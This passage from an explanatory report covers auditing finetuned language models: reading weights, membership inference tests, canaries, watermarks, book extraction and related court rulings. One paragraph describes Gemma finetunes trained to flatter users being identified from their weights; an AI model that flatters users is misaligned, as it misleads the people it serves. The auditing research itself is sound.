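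But a correct answer may come from general knowledge about public datasets. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude correctly named the dataset for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with 90% and 92% confidence. However, it also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. When Ahmed scrambled the values within each layer of a CIFAR-10 network, which destroyed what it had learned, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

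Ahmed then moved the network's vehicle classes to different output positions. Claude correctly found which four outputs belonged together, so it had read some real structure in the weights. But it then named the classes according to CIFAR-10's usual order, and every name was wrong. A network with 32 by 32 pixel inputs and ten outputs looks like a CIFAR-10 model even without examining its weights. Many finetunes use popular datasets, so such guesses will often be right, and an auditor could mistake a correct guess for evidence from the weights.

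Kundu saw the same tendency in a replication with Claude Opus 5.5. Asked about three text models, trained on English, Python code and Japanese in Latin letters, Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts. It did better on four networks that played Atari games, naming the right game in 14 of 20 attempts even though all four had the same shape. It also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained.

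The most relevant result for an auditor comes from three pairs of finetunes of a 270-million-parameter Gemma model. One model in each pair had learned to flatter users, and Claude identified it from the weights in all six attempts. Random guessing would get all six right about once in 64 tries. In the original study, GPT-6 Astra failed all four attempts at a similar task. In both studies, the question named the behaviour to look for.

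## Testing whether one document was used

An author who suspects that a trainer used a particular book needs a membership test. This test compares how well the finetuned model predicts the book with how well it would have predicted the book without training on it. The second quantity is much harder to estimate.

The tests in this section need the probability that the model gives to each token of a text the investigator supplies. Many hosted services don't return these probabilities.

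### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Researchers first developed these tests for medical datasets, where showing that a person's record is in the data can reveal an illness. The simplest version for a machine-learning model uses the loss. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the tester flags as training data every text whose loss is below some threshold.

However, some texts are easier to predict than others, whether or not the trainer used them. A standard software licence will have a low loss in almost any language model, and an unusual poem may have a high loss even after training. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* shows this problem in a model that classifies small images. The loss test was right 60% of the time overall, against 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the test should be most reliable, only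 48% were training images.

The same paper proposes the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which estimates what the loss would be in each case. The tester trains many models similar to the target, some with the disputed example and some without it. The tester then fits a normal distribution to the losses in each group and computes

Λ = p(observed loss | example used) / p(observed loss | example not used)

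Suppose the loss on a text averages 2.0 in models that trained on it and 2.3 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A loss of 2.05 in the target model is then about 20 times as likely if the trainer used the text as if the trainer did not. An easy text would have a low average loss in both groups, so a low loss on it would not be evidence that the trainer used it.

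Training many copies of a large language model is expensive. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that LiRA works best with a large number of reference models, and that a related method may be better for someone who can afford only about 16. Most tests on finetunes use a single reference model, and the basic score is

s(x) = L_ref(x) − L_ft(x)

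where L_ref and L_ft are the average losses per token of the reference model and the finetuned model on text x. A high score means that the finetuned model predicts the text better than the reference model does.

### Why finetunes are easier targets

Membership tests do poorly on pretrained models. This was hard to see in many early evaluations because they compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier can tell such groups apart without using the model, and that the tests do little better than guessing on a fair comparison. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that carefully matches the used and unused texts, tried 18 tests on data from several stages of training, and the best had an AUC of only 0.68.

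A finetune usually has far fewer examples than pretraining, so each one has more influence on the weights. In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) varied the training set size for a small Qwen model. The AUC of their test fell from 0.870 with 10,000 texts to 0.724 with 250,000.

Trainers also often go through a finetuning dataset several times. On a fully finetuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, Ilić's team identified 54.1% of the training texts after one pass and 90.2% after three, at a 1% false positive rate.

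The base model is also a convenient reference, because it shows how well the model predicted the text before the finetune. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) got an AUC of 0.837 with the base model as the reference and 0.569 without any reference. The AUC was 0.774 when the reference was a model half the size from the same family, and 0.673 when it was a model from another family. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) found a similar gap for language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Their test had AUCs of 0.902 and 0.942 on two such models with the base as the reference, and 0.609 and 0.638 without it.

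An investigator who can't identify the base model can still use the test from *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025), which puts a similar text in front of the disputed one and measures how much this helps the model predict it. The similar text tends to help less if the disputed text was in the training set, because the model has already learned most of what it can from the disputed text. The test had an AUC of 0.942 on a set of medical conversations. The researchers assume that the base model was not already trained on the disputed texts, which is reasonable for private medical records but not for a well-known book.

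### Looking only at the tokens the model gets wrong

Ilić and colleagues call their test EZ-MIA, where EZ stands for "error zone". It uses only the positions where the finetuned model's most likely token is not the actual next token. At each of these positions t, the investigator computes

δₜ = log p_ft(xₜ) − log p_base(xₜ)

where xₜ is the actual token and both models have read the text before it. P is the sum of all the positive values of δₜ, and N is the sum of the negative values with their minus signs removed. The score is

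EZ = P / N

A score of 1 means the upward and downward movements balance. Here is a made-up example with five tokens from the middle of a recipe.

| Actual token | Base probability | Finetuned probability | Finetuned model's first choice | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1% | 4% | Preheat | +1.39 |
| the | 50% | 60% | the | not counted |
| hot | 2% | 4% | batter | +0.69 |
| cake | 10% | 5% | pan | −0.69 |
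| overnight | 3% | 6% | for | +0.69 |

P is 1.39 + 0.69 + 0.69 = 2.77 and N is 0.69, so the score is 4. To decide whether 4 is high enough for a flag, the investigator needs scores from similar texts that the trainer did not use.

The model's mistakes are informative because training affects those tokens more directly. Yu and colleagues found, in work on data attribution, that tokens a model already predicts confidently contribute very little to the gradient. A token the model gets wrong receives a much larger update, which may raise its probability a good deal without making it the first choice. Texts outside the training set don't get this direct update. In one test, using only the positions the model predicted wrongly gave an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.797 for only those it predicted correctly.

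Chen and colleagues similarly found that the largest improvements in a finetuned model came from words common to the whole subject, which also appear in texts the trainer did not use. These large values can dominate an average over the whole text, so their test compares the two models' losses on many short windows of 2 to 40 tokens. The score is the share of windows in which the finetuned model has the lower loss.

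Ilić's team tested EZ-MIA on finetunes with 10,000 training texts and 10,000 others from the same source. On WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they fully finetuned GPT-2 for three passes over the training texts. EZ-MIA identified 66.3% of these texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method and 5.2% for the basic difference in loss. At a 0.1% false positive rate, EZ-MIA identified 14.0%.

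The results vary a lot between datasets. On emails from the energy company Enron, EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.886 for an 8-billion-parameter model but caught only 3.3% of the training texts at a 1% false positive rate. Chen's team finetuned GPT-2 on synthetic lessons and found that their own test did no better than guessing. An investigator therefore can't apply a detection rate from a published experiment to a different finetune.

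The false positive rate can also change with text length. In one test, the unused texts that EZ-MIA wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all unused texts. A threshold set on long articles may therefore wrongly flag many short messages.

### Why adapters are harder to test

The training method greatly affects how many training texts can be detected. Ilić and colleagues finetuned three models on XSum, a collection of news articles, both fully and with LoRA adapters. The table shows the share of training texts that EZ-MIA caught at a 1% false positive rate.

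| Model | Full finetuning | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 99.0% | 17.6% |

For the smallest model, the rate falls from 82.6% to barely above the 1% that random flagging would give. Some of this drop may be because the adapters learned less, due to how the researchers trained them. For the two larger models, they list the same step size for both methods. *LoRA Without Regret*, which reports a wide range of training experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that the best step size for LoRA is about ten times that for full finetuning. With the right settings, LoRA learned as well as full finetuning on small and medium-sized datasets.

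*SOFT* (2025) made a fairer comparison by training a 6.9-billion-parameter model both ways until the two versions performed equally well. The LoRA version still revealed less about its training data. But Chen and colleagues cite other research in which LoRA's protection did not hold up at equal performance, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Training texts are also easier to detect when the adapter has a higher rank. In Chen's experiments, the share of training texts caught rose from 1.8% at rank 8 to 7.4% at rank 64, compared with 14.6% for full finetuning. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that detection stopped improving at a rank of around 50.

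Some adapters are quite easy to test. On AG News, EZ-MIA identified 46.7% of the texts used to train a Llama 2 adapter. Ran and colleagues tested adapters for the same model on three datasets and got best AUCs of 0.721 to 0.775 after three passes through the training data. After ten passes, the AUC approached 1. They also found that ordinary training choices can make detection harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training, lowered the best AUC by as much as 0.154 while the model's performance stayed fairly stable.

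A negative result on an adapter is therefore weak evidence that the trainer did not use a text. For the GPT-2 adapter in the table, the test gives a negative result for 98.5% of texts from the training set and 99% of other texts, so the investigator learns almost nothing from a negative result. For the fully finetuned Llama 2, the figures are 1% and 99%, so a negative result is 99 times as likely if the trainer did not use the text.

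An investigator could find out which of these situations applies by training similar adapters on known texts and measuring the detection rate. This would require a good guess at the trainer's settings. Asking the model to recite the text is not a reliable alternative. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that LoRA finetuning improved models at their task but typically made their output resemble the training text less than before.

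### The OLMo 2 experiment

Ideally, an experimenter would compare two models whose training differed only in whether it included the disputed document. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with OLMo 2 1B, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released the training data and enough information to reconstruct its order. The paper studied mid-training, a stage of 50 billion tokens that follows pretraining on 4 trillion.

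1. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict before mid-training.
2. A coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert into the training data. The other one stayed out.
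3. They repeated the official mid-training run with the same random seed and the same data order, but replaced a small part of the data with the chosen documents. These made up 0.135% of the tokens.
4. The institute's own run served as the control, since it had used the same data everywhere else.

The coin flip avoids the problem with the early evaluations, because any consistent difference between the inserted documents and their partners must come from the training.

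The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen, with one document from each pair inserted once. For every document, the researchers subtracted the new model's average loss per token from the control's. This is the score s(x) from earlier, with the control as an almost perfect reference model. The score was higher for the inserted document in 85.4% of pairs, by an average of 0.0221. A single use in training therefore made each token of a document about 2% more likely on average.

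This effect is far too consistent to be chance, but it rarely identifies a particular document. The AUC was 0.767, and at a false positive rate of 1% the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Without a reference model, no test had an AUC above 0.566.

The scores of papers left out of training also rose, by 0.0421 per token, because the model had trained on many similar papers. Inserted papers gained only another 0.0232. The shared gain also varied a lot between documents, so a paper the model had never seen could easily have a high score.

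Adjusting for the amount of noise in each document's score raised the share caught from 3.8% to 8.8%. Also setting a separate threshold for each kind of document raised it to 31.4%. Short, formulaic StackExchange posts were the easiest to detect. Even without the noise adjustment, the test caught 52.0% of them with their own threshold, compared with 5.5% of full scientific papers.

Repetition made detection much easier. The researchers inserted some papers several times and compared them with their partners.

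| Copies in the training data | Average effect per token | Caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. The detection rates for repeated papers are rough because each row had only about 100 pairs and one or two documents set the threshold.

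### One document or a whole collection

A publisher may only need to show that a trainer used the publisher's archive, rather than any particular article. The same weak scores can support that claim, because the variation between documents averages out over a collection while the effect of training remains.

The number of pairs required depends on d, the average difference within pairs divided by its standard deviation. For a test that detects real use 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the usual approximation is

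n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)²

In the OLMo 2 experiment, d was 0.71, which gives n = 12.3, rounded up to 13 pairs. Banaei and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs from their data, and the test succeeded in 81% of the draws. By the same formula, lowering the false alarm rate to 1% would require about 20 pairs.

These numbers depend on having a very good reference model. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference was an official run that used the same data in a different order, but 87 when it was the model from just before mid-training, which is all most investigators would have.

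The comparison documents also have to be comparable to the documents being tested. Banaei's team compared 13 papers with StackExchange posts, and the model had trained on neither. More than 99.9% of the time, the test wrongly concluded that the papers were training data. A larger collection would not fix this, because the difference between papers and posts doesn't average out. A publisher in a copyright dispute can't rely on random assignment to make the comparison fair, so the real false alarm rate is unknown.

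### What carries over to finetunes

The exact figures from the OLMo 2 experiment do not apply to finetunes, because a document inserted once among 50 billion tokens has much less influence than one of 10,000 examples in a finetune with three passes. The task can be much easier on a finetune, as the 66.3% and 82.6% from EZ-MIA show. The OLMo 2 experiment also covered only one model, with 1 billion parameters.

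Finetuning can also improve a model's predictions on documents that are similar to the training texts but were not used. Chen's team finetuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on synthetic lessons, and its loss per token fell by 0.393 on the training texts and by 0.331 on other texts from the same source. About five sixths of the improvement therefore did not depend on whether a particular text was used. An investigator who compares the finetune only with its base model, and has no unused texts of the same kind, could easily mistake this general improvement for evidence of use.

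In principle, a model finetuned on similar texts but not on the disputed one would be a better reference, since it would share the general improvement. Ran and colleagues tried reference models finetuned on another news collection, but these generally worked less well than the base model, perhaps because the collection was not similar enough.

The experiment also tested whether later finetuning hides earlier training. Banaei's team put both models through the full official post-training, which turns OLMo 2 into an assistant through supervised finetuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. On average, 89% of the effect survived, so a developer who trains a model on a collection of books and then finetunes it for chat would probably not remove the evidence.

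Individual documents became harder to identify after post-training, though. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and the documents that had the strongest effects before post-training often did not have the strongest effects afterwards. For StackExchange posts, the AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745.

### How often a flag is right

A false positive rate of 1% does not mean that 99% of flags are correct. Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 suspected documents and the trainer used 10% of them. At the rates from the OLMo 2 experiment, the test flags 3.8% of the 1,000 used documents, which is 38, and 1% of the 9,000 others, which is 90. Only 38 of the 128 flags are right, or about 30%. In general, if π is the share of suspected documents that the trainer used,

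share of flags that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies this to several of the results above, with π = 10% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| Case | True positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 adapter, XSum | 1.5% | 15 | 90 | 14% |
| OLMo 2, document inserted once | 3.8% | 38 | 90 | 30% |
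| Llama 2 adapter, XSum | 17.6% | 176 | 90 | 66% |
| GPT-2, full finetuning, WikiText | 66.3% | 663 | 90 | 88% |

Even in the last case, about one accusation in eight would be false.

The 10% is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. In the OLMo 2 case, 79% of the flags would be right if the trainer had used half of the suspected documents, but fewer than 1% would be right if the trainer had used 0.2% of them. An investigator who has other reasons to suspect a particular document, such as a leaked file list, can therefore put much more trust in a flag than one who tests everything in a library.

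## Copyright audits: proving that a model was trained on a work

Those calculations treat the test's false positive rate as known. In a copyright dispute, the rights holder would have to prove that rate to a judge. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody outside the company can prove it for a large commercial model, however good the test is.

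### The missing comparison

Zhang and colleagues define the false positive rate for a single work with a thought experiment. A trainer has collected a dataset D that includes the work x, and flips a coin to decide whether to delete x before training the model f. The investigator then computes some number T(f, x), such as the model's loss on x, and accuses the trainer if the number falls in a chosen range S. The false positive rate is

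FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | the trainer deleted x]

Training involves chance, so this probability is taken over all the models that the trainer might have produced without x. An outsider would have to train some of those models to estimate it, which would require the rest of D, the trainer's code and, for a large model, an enormous budget.

The test's false positive rate for x can be very different from the rate at which it falsely flags other works that the trainer can't have used, measured on the one available model. Suppose that half of all training runs without x would give x a low loss, while no run would give a low loss to any other unused work. An investigator who ran the test on those other works would count no false flags and report a rate of 0%, but the chance of wrongly accusing the trainer over x would be 50%.

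Comparing texts can still work if the disputed text was chosen at random from all the texts compared. Investigators usually compare it with later texts, carefully matched texts or unpublished drafts, and Zhang and colleagues find that none of these meets the condition.

### Later texts, matched texts and drafts

Texts from after the model's training cutoff can't be in its training data, but they also mention new people and events, and their topics and style may differ from those of earlier texts. A model may predict an article from 2016 better than one from 2024 just because its training data contains more about the world of 2016. A mismatch between texts caused large errors in the OLMo 2 experiment, where the test nearly always flagged unused scientific papers when the comparison texts were forum posts.

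Some researchers reduce this problem by comparing papers from the month before the cutoff with papers from the month after. But this doesn't show whether the model was trained on older works, and the official cutoff may be wrong. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that its training data may include material from after the stated date. The trainer may also have collected a source long before the cutoff. None of the tested papers would then be in the data, even if thousands of earlier ones were. A model is also more likely to memorise older works, because other people have had time to copy them.

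A newspaper could instead test whether the model predicts a published article better than its unpublished drafts. The final version is usually more polished, so a model might predict it better even without having trained on it. Choosing at random between equally good drafts would still not make the test reliable, because publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have picked "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia, but on none of the novels, would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia has so many pages about Harry Potter.

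A trainer in court could exploit these weaknesses. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe a trial in which an auditor presents a list of private images that a test has flagged. The accused company then produces new, closely similar images that everyone agrees it never used, and the test flags these too. In their experiments with image models, the false positive rate on these lookalikes was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. They conclude that the tests can identify a kind of image the model has memorised, but not reliably which image the trainer used.

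Rezaei and Liu compare this to an old problem in forensic science. In early studies of firearm matching, the gun that had fired the bullet was always among the candidates, and examiners made false matches 0.02% of the time. The rate was 1.5% in a study where the right gun could be missing.

### Whether the base model fills the gap

Finetuning costs much less than pretraining, so an investigator could afford to estimate a test's false positive rate by training many versions of a finetune without the disputed work. But this would require the rest of the finetuning data, which is secret in the cases considered here. The investigator could guess at that data, but the estimate would only be as accurate as the guess.

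The comparison requires a model that lacks only the disputed work. The base model doesn't meet this requirement, because it lacks all of the finetuning data. Chen's team found that most of a finetune's improvement on an article can come from training on similar texts, so an improvement over the base model doesn't prove that the finetune trained on the article itself.

The base model may also have been trained on the work, which can cause both false negatives and false positives. If the base model already predicts a novel well, finetuning on the novel may improve its predictions only slightly, and the test could miss it. Finetuning on similar prose could also make the model better at recalling the novel, which could produce a positive result even if the trainer never used it. The comparison is most reliable for texts that can't have been in the base model's training data, such as a company's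 internal manual.

### Random canaries

A publisher who plans ahead can make up for the missing comparison by planting a canary, a random string used later to test whether a model trained on the page. The publisher draws the string x at random from a set X, for example by adding a random nine-digit number to each article. The investigator then computes the model's loss on every string in X and accuses the trainer if x has one of the k lowest losses.

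Zhang and colleagues show that the false positive rate of this test has a simple upper limit:

1. Suppose that the trainer did not use x, and that the publisher's choice had no other influence on the training data. The model, and therefore its ranking of the strings, would then have been the same whichever string the publisher had drawn.
2. In any ranking, at most k strings are among the first k.
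3. The publisher was equally likely to draw each string in X, so the chance of having drawn one of those k is at most k divided by the number of strings.

FPR ≤ k / |X|

If the planted identifier ranks first among 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 0.1%. If the investigator accepts any of the top ten places, the limit is 1%. If two articles carry separately drawn identifiers and both identifiers rank first, the limit is one in a million. These limits hold for every possible model, so the investigator doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data or train a new model.

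The investigator can compare the real identifier with 999 randomly drawn nine-digit numbers instead of ranking all billion, and the limit on the chance of a false accusation is still 0.1%. That limit applies to one test of one model, so a publisher who checks 200 innocent models this way has an 18% chance of making at least one false accusation.

The string must also be one that nobody would quote or discuss, or it would have the same problem as Harry Potter's name. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding it in the web page's code, where text-collecting programs would find it but readers would not. The publisher should also keep dated proof of which string was drawn, since anyone who could choose the string after seeing the ranking could falsely accuse any trainer.

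For a finetune, the investigator should also rank the strings with the base model. If the planted string already ranks first there, someone used the page in earlier training, and the finetune's trainer may not have used it. If the string ranks first only after finetuning, that is evidence that the page was in the finetuning data.

Canaries can't help the author of a book already in circulation, and ranking them requires token probabilities, as membership tests do. Data cleaning may also remove canaries that look like errors, so a low rank is not evidence that the trainer left the article out.

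### Watermarks

A watermark spreads the random choice over the whole text. A random key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and a language model writes the publisher's text with a slightly higher probability of choosing green tokens. A model that trains on enough of this text also becomes slightly more likely to produce those tokens. The investigator then counts the green tokens in the model's output. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage has 28 green tokens when about 9 would be expected by chance, a result with a chance probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

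Like a canary, the key is random and independent of everything else the trainer collected, so investigators can calculate the false positive rate. According to Zhang and colleagues, they can detect such training with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text has the watermark. A single publisher is unlikely to supply 5% of a pretraining dataset, but 5% of a 10,000-example finetune is only 500 examples. The method could therefore suit a company that suspects a rival of finetuning on answers from the company's chatbot. It is much less useful to a novelist, who would have to let a language model choose some of the words.

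### How long an extract has to be

If a model writes out a long passage of a book, its author doesn't need a canary. Zhang and colleagues treat this as another ranking test, in which the real passage comes first among all the plausible continuations of a prompt. If P is the set of prompts the investigator tries and U is the set of plausible outputs, and if all of those outputs are about equally likely in advance, then

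FPR ≲ |P| / |U|

Suppose the investigator tries 1,000 prompts and each token of the passage has two plausible options. A ten-token passage then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, so the limit is 1,000/1,024, which is too close to 1 to be useful. A 50-token passage has about 10¹⁵ versions, which puts the limit below one in a trillion.

Some continuations of a text are more likely than others, because much of what people write is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff, then checked whether the model's most likely continuation matched the real one exactly.

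| Length of match | Passages in the training data | False positive rate, from later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent ten-token extractions could therefore have occurred simply because the text was predictable. The 0.04% for longer matches comes from a single passage that the model turned out to have seen before, so the real rate is probably lower. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words.

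These comparison passages are later texts, so they have the weakness that Zhang and colleagues describe. Cooper and colleagues accept that their false positive rates are only as reliable as the match between the two groups. For 50-token extracts, however, the false positive rate would have to be about 18 times as high to explain the result.

The prompt matters as much as the length. When Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of the model to repeat a passage word for word, it succeeded with 70.1% of passages from its training data and 70.6% of new ones. Searching through a huge number of prompts can also turn up one that makes a model likely to produce text that wasn't in its training data. They found a 22-token string of near-nonsense that made Llama 2 13B likely to produce a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

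### How much of a book a model contains

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models and found that the amount memorised varies greatly between books and also depends on the model. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models.

For models with public weights, an investigator can calculate the probability of a passage without waiting for the model to write it. Cooper and colleagues did this for overlapping 50-token passages in four books that were in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B. They compared each book with a later one by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*. They counted a passage as memorised only if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the later book, after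 removing quotations of older works, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

| Book | Share above the threshold | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

Only one passage from the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, exceeded the threshold, although the book was in the training data. Failing to extract a book is therefore weak evidence that the trainer left it out. Each threshold comes from one comparison book, so it has no measured false positive rate. The last column is safer because it excludes borderline passages.

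Many of these passages would never appear in practice. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, and a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% confidence. With 100,000 attempts per passage, an investigator could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, even though the model has memorised more than half of the book.

### Passages that finetuning brings back

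An extract shows that a model trained on the text at some point, but not whether it did so during finetuning. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* how extracts can mislead. They finetuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels by Haruki Murakami to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 51 books outside the finetuning data, by 32 other authors.

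The finetuned models reproduced long passages from some of these books. For GPT-4o, matches of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*. Before finetuning, GPT-4o had never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from any of the test books. Someone who compared only these two versions might well conclude that the trainer had finetuned the model on *Coraline*.

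Finetuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Finetuning on synthetic stories had much less effect. Liu and colleagues think that finetuning on text from the original training data reactivates what the model memorised during that training.

Their main measure is much weaker evidence than these long passages. It counts a word of the book as covered if at least one of 100 attempts per excerpt reproduces it as part of a match of five or more words. By this measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls the measurement invalid. Five words are too few to rule out coincidence, and a good model could reassemble the names, events and phrases in the summaries into a match. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book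 and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% although no single output matched more than 20 words of its excerpt.

In a revised version of the paper, Liu and colleagues report that an average of 48.5% of each book counted as covered in the Murakami experiment. Matches of five to nine words made up about three quarters of that coverage, and matches of at least 50 words only 5.6%. As a control, they compared each book with text that the models had written from summaries of unrelated books, which gave 11.1% coverage. This doesn't answer the objection about summaries, because the models weren't given a summary of the book their text was compared with. Cooper suggests repeating the whole procedure with books published after the models were trained, which would measure both kinds of false match.

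Cooper accepts the long matches as genuine and agrees that finetuning can bring out text from earlier training. Cooper's co-authors had already extracted *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT by finetuning it. So even if the coverage figures are much too high, an auditor who extracts a passage from a finetuned model still can't conclude that the model learned it during finetuning.

Testing the base model with the same prompts may not reveal what it had already memorised, because chat tuning can hide it. Liu and colleagues tested three stages of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The original pretrained model produced matches of up to 2,680 words. Coverage was 10.5% to 24.5% after chat tuning, and rose again to between 49.7% and 80.3% after finetuning on Murakami.

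An auditor can use this effect as a control by finetuning the same base model on unrelated novels and trying to extract the disputed passage again. If the passage appears, the base model had already memorised it, so extracting it from the suspect finetune is no longer evidence against that finetune's trainer. If several such controls never produce the passage but the suspect finetune readily does, the finetuning data is the more likely source.

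Even then, the extract doesn't show where the trainer got the text. Liu and colleagues searched two large web collections for the longest passages they had extracted. About 90% of those over 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% were missing once the search ignored case and punctuation, so most were available on the web. Nearly all the test books also appear in two well-known pirated collections, but this is only circumstantial evidence that the companies used those copies.

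### What courts have made of the evidence

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of its training data. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, summarise both rulings. (Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases.)

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the German music rights society GEMA sued over song lyrics that appeared in ChatGPT's replies. A Munich court ruled that the outputs infringed copyright and that the model itself contained a copy of the lyrics. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures, because it did not store its training data. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge might have decided differently if shown evidence that the weights retained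 copies.

The Munich court went further in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. It found infringement in the training, the model, the offering of the model to the public and the songs the model generated, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a work without keeping every detail, and relied on people's ability to get the originals back out.

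The German rulings are not final. *KI-Urteil* (2026) reports that OpenAI's case was still under appeal at the end of July 2026, and that the Suno ruling could also change. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno has to pay damages, though *KI-Urteil* describes the question of payment as unsettled.

The main US rulings have been about fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. In 2025, judges in California ruled that training on books was fair use in *Bartz v Anthropic* and *Kadrey v Meta*. The judge in *Kadrey* stressed that the plaintiffs had given too little evidence of market harm. *Bartz* ended in a settlement after the judge declined to dismiss the claims about pirated copies. In *Thomson Reuters v Ross*, a Delaware judge rejected the fair use defence, mainly because Ross was building a competitor to Thomson Reuters' legal research service. A New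 York judge let *The New York Times* proceed with its claim that the outputs of OpenAI's models were too similar to its articles.

By late August 2026, more than a hundred US suits over generative AI were pending, and no US court had decided whether a model is itself a copy of works it has memorised. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find a copy only where extracting the work is straightforward, which would make the cost of extraction relevant. Cooper estimates that generating the text for the GPT-4o part of the *Whack-a-Mole* experiments cost about $11,500. The result was scattered fragments that a reader could put in order only with the book.

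As the sources describe them, none of these rulings depended on a membership test. Lemley and Cooper note that the defendants in the US training cases conceded that the works were in their data and argued that the copying was lawful. Suno denied copying the songs directly but, according to *KI-Urteil*, admitted using "Forever Young" during development. Technical evidence mattered more for the separate question of whether the model contains the work, where the courts looked at what the model could reproduce.

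If the Munich court's view survives on appeal, a company that publishes the full weights of a finetune might also be distributing any songs or books that the base model memorised. Proving that its own finetuning data did not infringe copyright would then not be a complete defence.

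## Claims that dangerous knowledge has been removed

Some developers say their model lacks certain knowledge, usually knowledge that would help people build weapons or break into computers. The claim matters most for open models, since nobody can take back the weights once other people have downloaded them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that when Moonshot released the model in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. The original announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3.

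*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the announcement's cybersecurity section. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. It traced this to security-related text in a middle stage of training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

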